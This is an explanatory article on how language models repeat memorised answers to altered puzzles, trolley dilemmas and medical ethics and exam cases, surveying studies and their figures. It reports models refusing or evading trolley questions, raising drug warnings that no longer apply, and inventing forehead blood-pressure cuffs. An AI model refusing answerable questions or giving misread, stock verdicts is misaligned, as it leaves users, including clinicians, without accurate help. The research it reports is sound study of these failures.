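# Why Language Models Give the Familiar Answer to an Altered Ethics Puzzle

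## What goes wrong when a famous dilemma is slightly changed?

Large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can solve most famous riddles and discuss most famous moral dilemmas because those puzzles appeared many times in their training data. When someone changes one decisive fact, the usual answer no longer fits, but models often give it anyway. In an ethics case, this means the moral verdict applies to the familiar dilemma rather than the one the user described.

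The best-known example is a riddle about a surgeon. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a comparison of language models with human riddle-solvers, gives roughly this version. A father and son are in a traffic accident. The father dies, and an ambulance takes the boy to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and cries out that the boy is "my son". How can that be? The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Many listeners don't think of her because they picture a surgeon as a man, and the riddle is meant to make them notice that bias.

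This familiar form is the original version. An altered version has a small edit that changes the correct answer or leaves nothing to solve. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tried one in which the surgeon is the boy's father. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, some models still replied that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. This is a remembered answer, meaning one that fits the original version but not the altered version the model was given.

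Riley Goodside, an engineer known for probing chatbots, wrote a version that leaves even less room for doubt. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate on his son, and the question is how this is possible, though nothing needs explaining. In a shared conversation, Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral AI, replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother and that the riddle highlights gender bias, repeating both the answer and the moral of the original. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, tried the same text on Claude Sonnet 4, which answered that the boy must have two fathers. A second father would be needed only if the first had just died in a crash, and Goodside's text contains no crash.

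A model can answer an altered puzzle correctly and still repeat part of the familiar explanation. In an exchange posted to the forum thread *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, the mother dies in the accident, so the surgeon is the father. ChatGPT got this right but then explained that people often assume surgeons are male, which is irrelevant here because the surgeon is male.

### What a model has stored, and how it answers

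A developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model until it predicts well which word (or piece of a word) comes next. When a user asks something, the model continues the text in a way that its training has made probable.

Famous puzzles recur in that training text, usually with their solutions close by. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Riddle Riddle* that the web also holds the reasoning that leads to each solution, so a model can pick up the explanation together with the answer. This is called memorisation, which means that a model stores particular training texts or their solutions and can reproduce them when cued. The same Princeton team gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 riddles and asked for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word.

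Memorisation is useful as long as the question really is the familiar one. Fascendini and colleagues edited a few words in each riddle to take the trick out, and average accuracy fell from 84.9% on the originals to 50.7% on the altered versions. The nine models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this is not only a story about the chatbots of 2024. (Why the stored version should outweigh the words on the page is a harder matter than the bare fact that it does.)

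A language model can give different answers to the same question. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks at random among the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which should make the output almost fixed, but they still saw answers change from run to run with every provider. A screenshot of a wrong reply therefore proves only that a model can err. To learn how often it errs, testers have to repeat each question. Fascendini and colleagues put every item to every model ten times, for 5,400 replies in all.

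The other is thinking mode, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The Princeton figures come from models with this mode off, but a model that reasons first can still get an altered puzzle wrong. In the essay *On Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes giving OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, a version of the riddle in which the surgeon sees the injured boy and says "I can operate on this boy!" The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

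### Five dead people on the track

The trolley problem works the same way, with more at stake. *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues) traces it to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967 and to the variants that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1985. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever and send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The original requires weighing the fact that five deaths are worse than one against the fact that whoever pulls the lever kills a person who would otherwise have lived. Philosophers still disagree about it, and a good reply explains the disagreement before taking a side.

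*Misguided Attention* (2024), a collection of altered puzzles that a programmer under the name cpldcpu keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a version in which the five people on the main track are already dead. The person on the side track is alive. If the bystander does nothing, nobody dies. If the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley kills someone and saves no one. Counting deaths and refusing to kill now recommend the same thing, which is to leave the lever alone. (One can hold that corpses deserve some respect. Hardly anyone would kill for it.)

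A reply that repeats the remembered answer is easy to recognise. It names the trolley problem and weighs five lives against one. It gives the utilitarian case for pulling the lever and the duty-based case against, then either recommends pulling it or says there is no right answer. Each sentence would make sense as a comment on the original dilemma. In the notes to the November 2024 edition of the collection, cpldcpu recorded that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved the altered version.

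The same failure is harder to see when the model reaches the correct verdict. A model might conclude that the bystander should not pull the lever because it is wrong to kill one person even to save five. It has misread the case and given one of the two stock answers to the original, but anyone who marks only the verdict will count this as a success. Williams and Huckle's marking scheme partly guards against this by giving a correct answer full marks only if the reasoning is sound, and 60% if the reasoning is wrong.

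*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (Lingo, Arroyo and Chhajer, 2024) tests several models on an altered trolley problem and prints their replies. In this version, the trolley is rolling away from five people, and the question is whether pulling the lever affects anyone's life. GPT-4o-mini recited the classic dilemma, warned that the trolley would hit the five, and scored zero.

### Three kinds of edit

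A good reply depends on how the edit changes the puzzle. Some edits remove the conflict. The five dead people are one example. In another, from the Mount Sinai work, the parents have already consented to their child's blood transfusion, which they refuse in the original. Logic puzzles can be edited in the same way. In one, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without letting one eat another. Williams and Huckle give him a boat with three secure compartments, so he can take everything over in one trip.

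Williams and Huckle's puzzle about crossing a bridge at night shows in some detail how a remembered answer forms. Four people need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross, and they share one torch. In the original puzzle, the bridge holds only two people at a time, and the fastest possible total is 17 minutes. Williams and Huckle left that limit out, so all four can cross together in 10 minutes. Lingo and colleagues found that o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all answered 17. GPT-4o even called the two-person limit the key constraint, though it appears nowhere in the question. The question does describe the bridge as old and rickety, which partly excuses the mistake, but GPT-4o had put the missing limit back and solved the original puzzle.

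Other edits reverse a fact, so the old answer is wrong even if the puzzle still needs solving. Examples are the surgeon who is the father and an inverted Monty Hall problem in cpldcpu's collection. In the original Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to show a goat and offers a switch. The first pick is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. The inverted version has two cars and one donkey, and the host reveals a car. The first pick now wins two times in three, and switching wins only if that pick was the donkey, so the contestant should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models worked out a strategy for winning the donkey instead of a car.

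Other edits change who or what is at stake but still leave a real dilemma. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a page on an AI company's website, gave four models a case in which a trolley is heading for five people who tied themselves to the track, and pulling a lever would send it toward one person who tripped onto the other track. Two models voted to pull the lever and two voted to do nothing. GPT-5.4, which voted to do nothing, argued that the five had put themselves in danger on purpose. Four votes are very little evidence of how reliably models notice such a change, but they do show that noticing it does not necessarily settle the answer.

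The boundaries are loose. A trolley that rolls away from the five has had its direction reversed, and the conflict has gone with it.

### Why an altered dilemma has a wrong answer

According to *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), many of the value conflicts that models face have "no established ground truth", even after centuries of moral philosophy. A test that scored models on the original trolley problem would therefore mostly measure how much they agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

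Altered versions can avoid this difficulty if the edit removes the conflict or the reply contradicts a stated fact. A utilitarian and a believer in strict duties disagree about killing one person to save five living people, but they have no reason to disagree if the five are already dead. In the surgeon puzzle, a reply that calls the father a mother is wrong under any moral theory. In both cases the model has misread the puzzle, and a marker can identify the error without taking a position in ethics. When a real dilemma remains, as in Opper's poll, the marker can check only whether the reply took the new facts into account.

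An altered text can still have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer for each riddle, but found that some of the altered ones allow a second, more inventive solution that is logically valid. Their main results accept such solutions. Whether an answer is defensible can also depend on the exact wording. Claude's "two fathers" is idle speculation about Goodside's text, but it would be a good answer to a version in which one father dies in the crash and another is the surgeon.

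Another objection, that the model has charitably corrected a typing error, has some force. One reader who commented on Mollick's essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, admitted to at first taking "can operate" for a slip for "can't". But "emphatically male" and five dead people on a railway track are unlikely to be typing errors. A person who corrected a question would also normally say so, whereas o3 told Mollick that "it really is that simple".

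### How the examples came together in 2024

Most of the early examples came from people experimenting in public. Colin Fraser, a statistician, posted conversations in which he gave models slight variations on familiar problems, and both Mollick and the later academic literature credit him with the idea. The *Misguided Attention* repository dates from 20 May 2024 and grew with contributions from Reddit and GitHub users. Researchers later tested the explanation given there, that models mistake the altered problem for the original because the original appears so often in their training data. cpldcpu also noticed replies that alternated between reasoning about the original and reasoning about the altered version, and by January 2025 was reporting steady improvement, especially since OpenAI's o1 had introduced reasoning before the answer.

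Williams and Huckle, of the software company AutogenAI, quantified the observation in April 2024 by putting 30 questions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 38%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro lowest, at 16%, while 14 people who took the same quiz averaged 86%. They wrote that, on the puzzles, models often gave the solution to the original version found online. One question used the setting of the Monty Hall problem but had the host open no door, so that switching gains nothing. Claude 3 Opus identified it as the Monty Hall problem and advised that it is always better to switch.

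Only 12 of the 30 questions behind those scores are puzzles of this sort. The rest test such things as counting and spatial sense. More importantly, a question got into the set only if at least one of the models had failed it. The scores therefore show that the leading models of early 2024 did badly on some easy questions, but not how common such questions are.

By February 2025 the problem was familiar enough that Anthropic had added a precaution to the standing instructions for Claude 3.7. Willison reports that the model was to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before proceeding, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Larger and more uniform tests followed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) used Fraser's method to write 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, rewording any that allowed an unintended but valid answer. They tested eleven models, and the strongest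 scored almost perfectly on the originals but far lower on the variants.

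## What happened when researchers altered medical ethics cases and exam questions?

In July 2025 the journal npj Digital Medicine published *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, by Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, a team from Mount Sinai, Rabin Medical Center in Israel and elsewhere. According to Mount Sinai, the idea came partly from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick intuitive reactions with slower analysis, and partly from the observation that models make mistakes on lateral-thinking puzzles after small edits. The team wanted to see whether small edits would also cause mistakes on questions about what a doctor ought to do.

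Researchers combined puzzles, including the surgeon riddle, with altered versions of well-known ethics cases. They ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from their paper reprinted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas*. They reported "subtle blind spots" in models such as ChatGPT-o1, a reasoning model, according to MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025).

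### Parents who had already consented

In the original transfusion case, a child will die without a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. The doctors have to weigh the parents' faith and their authority over their child's care against the child's life. The usual textbook answer is that the doctors should get legal authority to give the transfusion.

The altered version states that the parents have already consented, so the doctors can go ahead. Mount Sinai reports that many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, even though there was none.

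This error is milder than pulling the lever to save five people who are already dead, because the child gets the blood either way. But doctors who followed the advice might call in the hospital's lawyers, or seek a court order against parents who already agree with them, and lose time and the family's trust. The error is also easy to miss because the advice to give the transfusion is correct.

It is hard to dispute that the model made an error in this case, because its reply contradicts a stated fact. The study is much weaker evidence of how often models make this error. Each question was run ten times, but there were only a few questions, and the paper describes its main table as showing examples "where LLMs struggled", so the selection favours failures, as it did in Williams and Huckle's quiz. Mount Sinai also reports no comparison with physicians, so we can't tell how many doctors, reading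 quickly, would also have missed the consent.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), a later study, compared the recommendations of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 medical ethics cases. The researchers wrote new cases to reduce overlap with existing sources, so there was no famous original for a model to repeat, and they deliberately set no correct answers. Any two models gave the same yes-or-no recommendation 79% of the time, but this doesn't show whether GPT-5 would account for the parents' consent in the altered case.

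### Questions on which habit gives the wrong answer

To find a test that has an answer key and was taken by physicians, we have to turn from ethics to clinical reasoning. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Scientific Reports), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions called mARC-QA (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus). The questions targeted what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps someone from seeing a better one.

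Some of the questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Medical texts often mention blood thinners and brain bleeds together, so one question gives a blood thinner to a patient who has no brain and therefore can't have a brain bleed. On a question about such a patient, GPT-4o argued for a possible bleed because the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal. Nobody could expect a normal EEG from a patient without a brain. The right answer was to ask for more history, since the patient's lethargy might have been longstanding.

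Other questions give a laboratory value near the cutoff at which doctors normally treat, then add context that means the cutoff doesn't apply. In others, the obvious treatment is plausible, but the facts given don't yet justify it. Just over half of the 100 questions include seeking more information as an option.

Kim and colleagues tested the models available by December 2024 and averaged 15 runs of each. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Five physicians (three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist) took the same test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The gap between the physicians and each model was statistically significant, but the sample of physicians was small.

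On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians chose a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those 20 right. Kim and colleagues read its explanations and found that it had followed constraints in the questions that most of the physicians had not. The physicians did better on average, but they too could make mistakes on this kind of question.

Unlike the transfusion dilemma, which is a known text with a known answer, the mARC-QA questions were new, so a model could not have been reproducing a stored solution to any of them. Only an association or a routine was familiar. If that is enough to mislead a model, the problem extends well beyond the few dozen cases that every ethics course uses.

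Habit may not explain all the wrong answers. One question involved measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking a doubtful reading, which fits that explanation, but it also made up special cuffs that can take blood pressure on the forehead. Medalpaca and Meditron, two models trained for medicine, scored close to zero because they went off topic. Expert review established that the questions were medically sound, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the test as a measure of the Einstellung effect. They also had no ordinary version of each question for comparison, so a model that got a difficult question wrong might have failed the ordinary version too.

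### Taking the right answer off the list

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues compared each altered question with its original. They started with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. In each, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and changed nothing else. A clinician then checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions.

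In one question, a newborn has a foot that turns inward. As Dolan (2025) explains in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, the condition usually corrects itself, so the original answer is "Reassurance". The altered version removes that option, so a model has to reject every treatment listed to answer correctly.

All six models did worse. The two built to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, and o3-mini fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each dropped by between 18 and 25. Bedi and colleagues had instructed every model to reason step by step, so hurried one-word answers alone don't explain the drops.

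The researchers argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. That claim is too strong. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and choosing the best option is easier than establishing that none is acceptable. Once the best option is removed, the second best can look acceptable. A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom right in exams. Physicians might lose marks for the same reasons, but none took this test, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to language models.

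The study by Bedi and colleagues also differs from the transfusion case because it changed the answer options, not the patient's details. A model that picks a wrong treatment for the newborn's foot isn't giving the remembered answer, because that answer is no longer one of the options. The study is therefore better evidence that models rely on the list of options than that they overlook a changed fact. Bedi told Dolan that 68 questions from one exam "isn't the full picture of AI capabilities".

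Models from 2026 still depend heavily on the answer choices. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions with the choices and then without them, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. Again, the researchers did not test physicians for comparison, and anyone finds it harder to produce an answer than to recognise one.

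In the same study, Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested how much memory of the questions could explain high scores. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so for about a quarter of the questions. This suggests memorization because a specific patient's story is hard to guess from four options, though distinctive options can give it away. If the models had been relying on memorized questions, their accuracy should have been far lower on the ones they couldn't reconstruct. With the choices visible, it was only 7.4 points lower on average. Recall of individual questions therefore probably accounts for a small part of these exam scores, even if it contributes to particular errors.

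### Changing one fact about the patient

The research closest to the case of the consenting parents examines whether changing the patient changes the model's answer. Three tests from 2026 did this with pairs of cases, but none had physicians answer the same questions.

For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases covering 49 diseases. They started with cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, then had a language model replace the symptoms that pointed to one diagnosis with symptoms that pointed to the other. Most of the patient's story stayed the same. They counted how often a model that had diagnosed the original correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered version. GPT-5 did this 52% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 43% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it 61% of the time.

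When GPT-5 had solved the original case in a pair, it got the altered version right only 29% of the time. Most of its errors repeated the original answer, but in 19% of these pairs it gave a third diagnosis. In more than a third of the errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 had ignored the decisive symptoms altogether.

The cases were unusually hard, however, so the measured rate is weak evidence about ordinary patients. GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the originals correctly, which is unsurprising because the selection favoured patients who could almost as easily have had a different condition. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, so careless editing is unlikely to explain the result.

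Doctors wrote the 217 pairs of cases in *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a test in maternal and child health. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed about 26% of the altered cases whose originals they had solved. This figure measures something different from GPT-5's 52%, because Adewuyi and colleagues counted any wrong diagnosis as a failure, whether or not it repeated the original case's diagnosis.

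Their figure should also be compared with a baseline, since GPT-5.4 got 23% of the original, unedited cases wrong. If it fails 26% of the altered ones, the edits may have little effect. The comparison is rough, because a model that has solved one case should have a better than average chance with a closely related one. The test shows that a model can solve one case and fail a similar one, but it is weak evidence that the models were answering as if the cases were unchanged.

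### Warnings that outlast their reason

Drug safety offers the best clinical parallel to the transfusion case. Many drug warnings apply only to certain patients, such as people over a given age, pregnant women or people with poor kidney function. A model that has learned such a warning also has to drop it when the reason for it is gone, much as it has to drop the advice about overriding parents once they consent.

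In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 467 questions based on published prescribing rules. In 284 of them, the patient's details are fixed and the model has to apply the rule. In the other 183, a change in one detail determines whether the rule applies. Average accuracy across 28 models was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed cases.

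The two sets contain different questions, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. It is more revealing to compare the changed cases where the new detail made a warning apply with those where it removed one.

| Model | Correct when the warning applies | Correct when the warning no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.6% | 50.0% |
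| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were much better at raising a warning than at dropping one, as would be expected if the drug's name triggered the warning and the patient's details had too little influence. Not every 2026 model had this imbalance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at dropping warnings than at raising them, but it answered both questions correctly in only 48% of the linked pairs.

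Some of the imbalance may come from the format. When a warning no longer applies, the right answer is often "None of the above", and Bedi and colleagues had already found that models do badly when an option like that is correct. The scoring was also strict, because a model got credit only for selecting exactly the right set of drugs. These points make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped outdated warnings more than twice as reliably as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same format.

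A hospital that chose a model by its marks on ordinary exams would learn very little about whether the model could tell when a rule had stopped applying. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 an unaltered official sample paper of 193 questions from a British exam for physicians. It answered 94.8% correctly in its fast mode and 97.2% in thinking mode. On Hou and colleagues' changed cases, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, although the two tests cover different material and score answers differently.

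### Consequences for patients and clinicians

The harm from such an error depends a good deal on who reads the reply. A doctor who has just talked to the parents knows that they consented and would probably see immediately that the advice about overriding them was wrong, but a medical student working through the case alone might not. According to the Mount Sinai paper, in a passage reprinted by Mind Matters, medical schools are beginning to use ChatGPT in ethics tutorials. A student there could learn the standard answer to a dilemma without practicing how to check whether the case actually involves that dilemma.

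Unneeded drug warnings are harder to catch because caution looks responsible. A prescriber who accepts one may withhold a suitable drug or switch to a worse one, and nobody will record this as a mistake. A diagnosis that no longer fits the case is more dangerous, since the patient may be treated for the wrong disease while the actual disease gets worse.

Clinicians cannot rely on asking a model again to catch a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured models' confidence by how often their answers agreed across repeated runs, and found that even the best models were overconfident, often repeating the same wrong answer.

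The researchers picked or built cases that were likely to expose errors. The studies involved no real patients, and no clinician was using a model to make a decision. Nobody knows how often a real patient's record resembles a familiar case with one decisive fact changed, so these percentages can't be converted into a rate of harm. Mount Sinai's team planned to test a wider range of clinical examples, and in October 2026 the hospital announced a study of safety prompts for clinical use.

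For now, the researchers mostly recommend supervision. Bedi and colleagues would limit models to supportive roles with human oversight until they can handle unfamiliar cases, and Nadkarni, a senior author on the Mount Sinai study, calls AI "a complement to enhance clinical expertise". Supervisors have to check the recommendation itself against the patient's facts, because Hou and colleagues found that models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanations but kept the old warning in their final answers. A busy doctor who saw the patient's correct age or kidney function in the explanation could easily assume that the model had taken it into account.

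## Do models' moral judgements follow the meaning of a case or its wording?

A model might mishandle famous dilemmas and exam questions only because its training data held so many copies of them. Most moral judgements concern more ordinary acts, such as returning a lost briefcase or copying a classmate's answers. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 such acts from earlier psychology studies and changed a few words in each, so that the sentence looked nearly the same but meant something else. If a model's ratings depend on meaning, they should change about as much as people's do.

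In 2023 a team led by Danica Dillion found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at .95. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other.) The result encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues, who were testing this idea, suspected that the match held only for wording close to the models' training data.

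### Thirty acts, each with a small change

Some changes were tiny. In one item, the reason for cutting off a village elder's beard changed from "to shame him" to "to shave him". The researchers had 374 people in the United States rate how ethical each act was, from -4 to +4. Each person saw either the original or the reworded items, so nobody could compare the two versions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama with extra training on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. People and models received the same instructions, which said that some acts might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. A model that read "shave" as a mistake for "shame" was therefore not following the instructions.

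In one original item, a person campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When the item was reworded so that the prisoners were rightfully convicted, people's average fell to -1.35, which is mild disapproval, while GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only to 3.81. Someone could defend the second campaign, for example by arguing that the sentences were too harsh, and people disagreed about it more than about any other reworded item. But GPT-4o-mini approved of both campaigns almost equally, even though the first doesn't need such an argument.

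| What changed in the item | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | -2.94, 0.48 | -3.90, -3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner / its key | 3.36, -0.47 | 3.64, 3.74 |
| Paid debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56, -0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon to win / ran on the course to win | -2.51, 1.22 | -3.80, -3.90 |
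| Set traps for stray cats / for rats | -2.78, 1.24 | -3.96, -1.59 |

The rat trap example shows that rewording could shift GPT-4o-mini's ratings slightly. But its average rating didn't cross zero, the line between approval and condemnation, on any of the 30 items, while people's average crossed it on eight.

People's ratings of the original and reworded items correlated at .54, compared with .99 for GPT-4o-mini, .89 for GPT-3.5, .83 for Centaur and .80 for Llama. The average size of the change in ratings was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.25 for Centaur and 1.18 for Llama. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher on the original items, but only at between .46 and .64 on the reworded ones.

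That near-perfect match on the originals was easier to achieve than it sounds, because people's average ratings were all either below -1.9 or at least 2.4. A model could get a high correlation just by telling good deeds from bad ones. A correlation can also be high when two raters differ in how strongly they approve or condemn. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people, but 52 of the 60 ratings differed clearly from the human ones.

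The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between people's .54 and these two models' figures was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 items, a test can easily miss a real difference. A second analysis tested whether one line could describe how both people's and a model's ratings changed, and found that each model needed its own line. Even so, Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did, so the models were not just repeating their ratings of the originals.

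### Kittens, mosquitoes and a retest

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the reworded items "often semantically incoherent", citing one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten and another in which someone closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. (Dillion led the 2023 study being criticized, so this is partly a reply.) The objection is reasonable, because people who can't tell what a sentence means will probably rate it near the middle of the scale, and it isn't clear what a model should do to match them. People rated the item about laying off a squad of surrendering enemy troops 0.04, which may reflect confusion more than moral neutrality.

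However, the objection doesn't apply to the clearest items, such as feeding one's children or freeing the guilty. People seem to have understood even the mosquito item, since they condemned shutting out an elderly neighbour (-2.36) but mildly approved of shutting out a mosquito (1.22). GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at -3.47 for the neighbour and -3.28 for the mosquito. If a sentence is incoherent, the sensible response is an uncertain rating near zero, but GPT-4o-mini gave the rescue of the tree 3.61.

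Dillion and colleagues also retested the question on GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked people how confusing each of Schröder's items was and added 72 new pairs, which 727 people rated. Models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear, which suggests that the confusing items understated how well the models of 2025 matched people. This result doesn't show that the models would detect a single decisive word, because the new pairs changed the wording as well as the meaning, for instance by varying how much harm an act did or whether it was intentional. A model that attends mostly to wording would have had more cues than it did with "wrongfully" and "rightfully".

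### Naming the trolley problem and describing it

A researcher can name the trolley problem without telling the story, so that the model has to supply the case from its training. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl did this with a prompt that began "You know the Trolley Problem" and then asked "Should I pull the lever?" They found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini said yes much more often than GPT-4o, and wondered whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian, meaning more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several.

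Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 on four OpenAI models and added a version that described the scenario in full. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt named the problem and 100% of the time when the prompt described it. Most of the gap comes from the 69% of replies to the named version in which GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer. The remaining replies split about evenly between yes and no, so describing the case both eliminated the non-answers and made the clear answers all yes.

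GPT-4o's reluctance to answer also depended on how the question was phrased. When Himmelreich changed it to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time. It seems to have been more cautious when asked for personal advice than when asked a general moral question. On the standard trolley problem, the name alone changed whether GPT-4o would answer, but there is little sign that it changed the other three models' views. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini said yes every time in both versions, and o3 went from 86% to 94%.

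A model that consistently answers "yes" may not be making a moral judgement. GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, so its perfect consistency score may partly reflect a bias towards the word "yes".

The name mattered more in the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. When the prompt named the problem, o3-mini said yes to pushing 2% of the time, said no 12% of the time, and otherwise refused to answer. When the prompt described the problem instead, o3-mini said yes 71% of the time and never refused. The description also seems to have shifted the balance between yes and no, although only about 14 out of 100 replies to the named version gave a clear answer. GPT-4o refused to endorse pushing in every version.

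The answers also varied by date. On 5 March, GPT-4o answered yes to the named trolley problem 30% of the time. Nine days later, with the same prompt and model version, it answered yes 14% of the time. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two studies of the same model may therefore be unrelated to the wording the researchers changed.

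### The Mona Lisa and the lobsters

Absurd trolley problems keep the familiar set-up but change what is at stake. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 of these problems from an online collection on which the public has cast more than 100 million votes. They told each model to answer yes or no without evasion and then explain its answer.

In one case, pulling the lever saves five people but destroys the original Mona Lisa. Every model chose to pull it, as did 74% of the public. This is almost no evidence of whether the models noticed the painting, because they all pulled the lever in the standard problem too. A model that answered every trolley problem from habit would have given the same reply as one that read the case carefully. A useful test needs a case in which the habitual answer is wrong, such as one where the trolley is heading for five people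 who are already dead.

The collection's closest test of whether models pull the lever out of habit is a case where the trolley is heading towards nothing and the only reason to pull is as a prank. None of the models pulled the lever, although 65% of the public did. This is some evidence that the models don't pull it blindly.

The models split almost evenly on the lobster case, but it is unclear which dilemma they were given. Ding and colleagues list the case as a trolley heading for five sentient lobsters, then analyse it as a choice between a cat and five lobsters. They also collected only one reply for each combination of model, case and instruction, so a split on one case could be due to chance.

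Their larger finding came from comparing a neutral prompt with nine that told the model to follow a particular outlook. Models pulled the lever in 82% of cases when told to be utilitarian and in 31% when told to put family loyalty first, against 66% with no such guidance. This is not a fault in itself, since we would expect an instruction about values to change the answers. But when told to follow deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, models gave an explanation that contradicted their answer 14% of the time, so the instruction had affected the explanation and the verdict separately.

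### Verdicts that move when the facts stay the same

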